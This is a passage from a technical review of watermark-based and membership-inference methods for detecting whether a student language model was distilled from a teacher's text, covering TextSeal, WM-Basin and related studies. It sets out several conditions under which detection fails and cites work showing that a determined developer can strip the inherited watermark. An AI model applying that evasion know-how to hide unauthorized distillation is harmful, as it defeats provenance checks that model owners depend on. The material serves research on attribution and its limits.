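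### Membership inference and synonym marks

When the tester has an open model and exact records, membership inference does as well as the watermark test and doesn't need a watermark. Sander and colleagues cut the stored texts into pieces of up to 256 tokens and measured the student's loss on each, corrected for how easily the piece compresses, since simple text has a low loss even if the student hasn't trained on it. They compared these losses with those on new text from the teacher. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, gave a p-value of about 10⁻³⁰ when the student had trained on all the stored text.

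The method gets worse as d falls. At d = 2%, the student has never seen 98% of the stored texts, so the two distributions can differ by at most two percentage points. Below about 2%, the method no longer reached a p-value of 10⁻⁵, and at d = 0 its results were random. With ρ = 5%, the watermark test's p-value stayed below 10⁻⁵ even at d = 0.

Membership inference has improved since, but from a low level. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) check whether a fine-tuned model, where it predicts the wrong token, still gives the right one more probability than the original model did. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, they identify 14.0% of the training examples, compared with 1.8% for earlier work. On *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark that covers several stages of training, the best method ranks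 a training text above a comparable unseen text only 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. These figures are for single texts, so they can't be compared directly with results from a test that pools thousands of texts.

Other researchers had designed marks specifically to catch imitation. He and colleagues replaced certain words in a model's answers with synonyms, so that a student trained on them would use those synonyms unusually often. Their test assumes that the natural frequency of each synonym is fixed, and small errors in that assumption add up over long texts. Sander and colleagues ran the published code on instruction answers that carried no mark at all:

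| Lines of unmarked text | p-value |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.16 |
| 500 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1,000 | 8.8 × 10⁻¹³ |

With 1,000 lines, the test would almost certainly flag an innocent developer's model. Zhao and colleagues designed another watermark to protect against distillation, but its test requires texts from the student model's training data, so an owner without records of those texts can't use it. The test also relies on a threshold set by experiment and gives no p-value.

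### Other watermarks and weaker marks

The paper's best-known result, a p-value below 10⁻⁵ with 5% of the training data watermarked, applies to one watermark and one fine-tuning method. Sander and colleagues say that 5% is not always enough, but they expect comparisons between settings, such as the advantage of an open model, to carry over.

*STAMP Your Content* (2025) reports a case in which the test failed. It compares a rival method with the version of reading mode that Sander and colleagues built to detect leaked test questions. The model had trained on two benchmarks with a weaker watermark (δ = 2), and the marked questions were repeated four times. Reading mode gave p-values of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.13 on the other, while the rival method detected the training.

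All the watermarks in the 2024 experiments hash a window of preceding tokens. Sander and colleagues believe that other watermarks of this kind are radioactive too, but they did not test watermarks that work differently. Some of these depend on the meaning of the whole preceding text. Another, by Kuditipudi and colleagues, uses a fixed sequence of keys and has no formula for the p-value, so the tester must repeat the scoring with many random keys. Each score takes about a million times as much computation, and a p-value of 10⁻¹⁰ requires about 10¹⁰ repetitions, so the whole test takes about 10¹⁶ times as much.

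*Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) adapts the test to a watermark of this family by comparing the suspect's score with the scores of models that never trained on the marked data. This needs no formula, but the number of comparison models limits how low the p-value can go. With 99 models, the lowest p-value a simple ranking can give is 0.01, so reaching 10⁻⁵ would take about 100,000 models or an assumption about how their scores are distributed.

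## Distilled reasoning models: detection with weights and from text alone

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. All of Anthropic's evidence concerned how the companies collected the text. In addition to using network data, Anthropic matched request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and compared the timing of the MiniMax traffic with MiniMax's public product roadmap. In some cases, other firms told Anthropic they had seen the same activity.

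The NSA, CISA and FBI followed in September with *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names six companies and lists American models that they distilled. Its executive summary describes proxy services, shared subscriptions and requests spread over several providers. It recommends that American companies monitor accounts, subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers and share information, but it does not recommend testing finished models for a watermark.

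Anthropic announced a watermark for Claude's text in August, to comply with the EU AI Act's requirement that providers mark AI-generated content, according to its page *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). The page doesn't mention distillation, and neither it nor the February report claims that a watermark has identified a distilled model. A watermark could not have helped with the campaigns in the February report, because Claude's text didn't carry one yet.

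Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024 and Google uses in Gemini. The software draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and runs a knockout tournament among them. Numbers computed from the key and the window decide each match. As in Aaronson's scheme, each token keeps its original probability on average over keys.

The watermark may be poorly suited to detecting the distillation that Anthropic described. All three campaigns sought Claude's abilities in areas such as coding, tool use or reasoning, and Anthropic says that code generally carries less of the watermark than other text. The mark also contains nothing about the user, so it can't show which account supplied a student model's training data. Outsiders would have trouble checking an accusation too. Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and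 You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people can't test for the mark, and that the laboratories tightly control their detectors and keys.

### With the weights and the training text

Reasoning models write out their working, called a trace, before they answer. Traces are valuable for distillation because the student model can learn the method as well as the answer. In May 2026, *TextSeal* tested whether a student trained on watermarked traces becomes radioactive.

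The TextSeal watermark is Aaronson's scheme with two keys. For each token, it uses one key with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The same window of preceding tokens can therefore produce different next tokens, which makes loops less common. The detector computes the usual score, −ln(1 − R), under each key and adds the two scores with weights 0.9 and 0.1.

The teacher, a 14B reasoning model from DeepSeek, generated watermarked solutions to 5,000 maths problems with k = 3. The researchers discarded solutions that were unfinished, repetitive or wrong, and fine-tuned a 3B student, Qwen2.5-3B, on the remaining 2,352 using LoRA (Q-LoRA without compression). The student's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 64.5% to 79.9%. A student trained on unmarked traces reached 75.5%, so there is no sign that the watermark made the traces less useful.

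Reading mode on the training traces gave a p-value of 2.1 × 10⁻⁸⁴. Weighting the tokens by entropy lowered it to 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p_v ln p_v.

The weighted test rescales the entropy within each trace, then multiplies each token's score by the square root of its rescaled entropy. This gives more weight to uncertain positions, which carry most of the watermark. The weighted sum no longer follows the simple gamma distribution, so the test computes the p-value from a gamma distribution with the same mean and variance as the weighted sum.

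The researchers compared eight weightings and reported the best. Correcting for that choice would multiply the p-value by at most eight, too little to matter here. A tester with weaker evidence should choose the weighting in advance. An appendix table gives a much larger p-value, about 10⁻³⁶, for what appears to be the same student and weighting, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The same table gives about 10⁻²⁵ for Aaronson's scheme and 10⁻¹⁴ for SynthID.

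Any of these values would be overwhelming evidence, but this is the easiest setting for a tester because the researchers had the student's weights and the exact traces it was trained on. All of those traces were watermarked.

### From text alone

*Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) addresses the much harder case in which the model is closed and the tester has no records. It compares a new test, WM-Basin, with the closed-model test from the 2024 work led by Tom Sander and Pierre Fernandez, who are also co-authors of this paper.

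They used the same 14B teacher and the TextSeal watermark, and distilled 1,200 students for each window length. The 24 kinds of student ranged from 135 million to 8.2 billion parameters, with up to 50 of each in the results. Each student trained on 1,900 traces, all watermarked. Both tests then scored the same text, about a million tokens per student.

| Window k | False-positive rate | 2024 text test | WM-Basin |
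|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 52% | 86% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 29% | 79% |
| 2 | 1% | 29% | 78% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 12% | 66% |
| 3 | 1% | 7% | 65% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.3% | 45% |

The 2024 test does far worse here than it did in its original trial, where it gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁵ at k = 2 with only 10% of the data marked. Several conditions differed between the two trials, and no experiment fully separates their effects.

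The original trial used a strong green-list watermark (δ = 3), while TextSeal does not favour any token on average. This difference is probably not the main cause, because Chang and colleagues also tried a green list with δ = 2 and γ = 0.5. The 2024 test detected only 8% of those student models at k = 1 and a 0.1% false-positive rate. The difference between δ = 2 and δ = 3 may still matter.

The training data also differed. The 2024 students trained on about 14 million tokens of instructions and answers, while the 1,900 traces came to roughly six million if they were about as long as those in the TextSeal experiment. Quantity can't be the whole explanation, though, because the 2024 student with a 10% watermarked share saw only about 1.4 million marked tokens. The kind of text probably matters too, since a mathematical derivation leaves fewer free choices than a general answer. The gains from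 entropy weighting support this. In a group of 50 students, weighting raised the 2024 test's detection rate from 28% to 60% at k = 1 and from 6% to 40% at k = 2, but the rate stayed at 2% at k = 3. The table above uses the unweighted version, so it understates how well the older approach can work with short windows.

LoRA probably weakened the trace too, as Q-LoRA did in the 2024 experiments.

Lowering the sampling temperature can make detection harder still. The software divides the logits by the temperature T before applying the softmax, so a lower T concentrates probability on the most likely tokens and leaves the watermark fewer likely tokens to select from. At k = 1 and a 0.1% false-positive rate, the 2024 test detected 26% of students when the teacher wrote at T = 1.0, but only 2% at T = 0.7. The main comparison used T = 1.0, the most favourable of the three temperatures tried, so low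 temperature doesn't explain the poor results there.

Detection depended heavily on the teacher. With k = 3 and a 0.1% false-positive rate, the 2024 test caught 64% of students distilled from Llama-3.1-8B and 42% of those distilled from QwQ-32B, but only 2% of those distilled from gpt-oss-120B. Chang and colleagues trained these students for eight passes instead of three, which may have made detection easier. They attribute the differences between teachers to repetition, because the 2024 test can only use windows that recur. In the Llama students' text, 92% of two-word sequences were repeats, compared with 65% for the gpt-oss students.

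More text doesn't solve the problem. The 2024 test did best with roughly the first half-million tokens and then got worse, because de-duplication limits the signal it can collect while the number of scored tokens keeps growing.

### Gradients and decoy keys

WM-Basin measures the overall direction in which training on a text would push a model, rather than looking for particular windows. It checks whether the teacher's key produces the same direction.

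1. The tester takes a small model that has never seen the watermark, called the probe, and briefly trains a LoRA adapter for it on about 450 unmarked traces from the teacher. The probe then stays fixed.
2. The tester collects the student's answers to 1,900 new prompts. For each answer y to a prompt x, they compute the gradient ∇ log p(y | x), which is the direction of change in the adapter that would most increase the probability of that answer. They average the gradients and compress the result to 8,192 numbers.
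3. The teacher answers 512 other prompts with its real key, and again with each of 999 decoy keys that nobody has used to serve customers. The tester computes an average gradient for each key in the same way.
4. The tester removes from every gradient the directions that ordinary models share.
5. The tester measures the cosine of the angle between the student's gradient and each key's gradient, and ranks the real key among the decoys.

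If the probe had written the answers, the gradients would average to zero, so the average reflects how the writer's token probabilities differ from the probe's. A fixed key makes the teacher slightly more likely to choose certain tokens after certain windows. A student that has learned these preferences should have an average gradient shifted in the same direction as the teacher's. Every token contributes to the average, including those whose windows the student never repeats.

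Most of the gradient is unrelated to the key. All models that solve mathematics problems in English have much in common, so the student's gradient resembles every key's gradient. To find this common part, Chang and colleagues had 43 ordinary models answer the prompts at three temperatures each, then identified the 100 directions in which the resulting gradients varied most and subtracted them. At k = 1 and a 5% threshold, this raised the detection rate from 70% to 92%.

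With M decoys, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of decoys with a cosine at least as high as the real key's) / (M + 1).

If the student never learned from text marked with the real key, that key is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, because it is just another random key. This holds whatever the distribution of the cosines, so the test needs no formula for the watermark's score. The test also worked with SynthID, detecting 78% of 50 students at k = 3 and a 0.1% false-positive rate, compared with 4% for the 2024 test.

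A test with 999 decoy keys can't give a p-value below 0.001. Each key takes about 27 minutes on one GPU, or 450 hours for all 1,000. A p-value of 10⁻⁵ would require about 100,000 keys and 45,000 GPU-hours. The tester can reuse the results for other suspected students, each of which takes less than two GPU-hours once its answers have been collected.

As with the 2024 tests, the guarantee holds only on average over keys. Chang and colleagues checked all 1,000 keys on text from the ordinary models. At a threshold of 5%, the median key raised false alarms 4.3% of the time, but one key in ten did so at least 9.9% of the time, and the worst did so about a quarter of the time. With only 129 sets of answers, some of this spread is chance, but chance alone would rarely push the worst key above 13.5%. A company should therefore test its key on models not trained on its watermarked text before accusing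 anyone.

### Where the new test fails

All the students in the main comparison trained only on watermarked traces. Chang and colleagues also varied the watermarked share, with k = 3, filling the rest of the training set with unmarked traces from the same teacher. WM-Basin did no better than chance when the share was 10% or less, and its detection rate exceeded 90% only when the share was 75%. The 2024 test never detected more than 2% of these students. WM-Basin is therefore no improvement on the 2024 test when a developer mixes a little of a chatbot's output into other data.

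The tester must also ask questions on the right subject. The next table shows detection rates for the same 100 students, all distilled on problems from the OpenR1-Math collection, with k = 1 and a 1% false-positive rate.

| Prompts given to the student | 2024 text test | WM-Basin |
|---|---|---|
| OpenR1-Math (new problems) | 49% | 100% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 49% | 74% |
| GSM8K (school problems) | 13% | 14% |
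| Programming | 19% | 5% |
| General chat | 4% | 1% |

WM-Basin loses most of its power on easier mathematics, so even testing on the right general subject may not be enough. On programming, the older test does better. These tests also used different standing instructions from those in the training data. The main experiments used matching instructions, which a real tester could not count on having. At k = 3 and a 0.1% false-positive rate, WM-Basin detected 45% of students on new OpenR1-Math problems with different instructions, compared with 88% in a similar group with matching ones.

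Among the 24 kinds of student, WM-Basin mostly missed those that had learned little mathematics. Chang and colleagues conclude that a distiller can escape detection only by giving up the ability it wanted, but at least one kind of student is an exception. Students based on Qwen3-8B-Base scored 87% on GSM8K at k = 3, yet WM-Basin detected only 24% of them at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

Developers usually go on training a model after distillation. Chang and colleagues gave the students further training on unmarked data and tested them again, with these detection rates at k = 1 and a 1% false-positive rate:

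| Further training | 2024 text test | WM-Basin | Open-model test on the training traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on code and science traces | 15% | 1% | 82% |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics in eight languages | 34% | 16% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning on logic puzzles | 14% | 100% | 100% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the new test does worse than the test it was meant to replace. It still worked after reinforcement learning, in which the student generates its own answers and learns from a reward for correct ones. But those runs changed the weights less than a tenth as much as the fine-tuning did, so they provide little evidence about heavier reinforcement learning.

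The open-model test still detects most of the fine-tuned students, and Chang and colleagues take this as evidence that the watermark remains in the weights. They call the region of weight space where it persists a basin. But in their appendix they acknowledge that the test used the student's own training traces, and that the result shows only that the student still retains them. On prompts the student had not trained on, the detection rate was 41 to 87 percentage points lower. An owner with the student's weights but no record of its training text therefore can't expect detection rates as high as those in the last column.

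### Deliberate removal and training on scores

These were all ordinary changes by a developer who wasn't trying to hide anything. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* that a developer determined to remove the inherited trace from a student model can do so.

A distiller can also avoid training on the teacher's text altogether. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers so that the scores could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. In *Radioactive Feedback*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) marked such scores. Their teacher added or subtracted up to five points out of 100 depending on secretly chosen features of the answer, such as which of two methods it used to solve a problem. At a nominal false-positive rate of 1%, their test flagged all eight marked students and none of 40 unrelated models,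 although training that targeted the mark could remove most of it.
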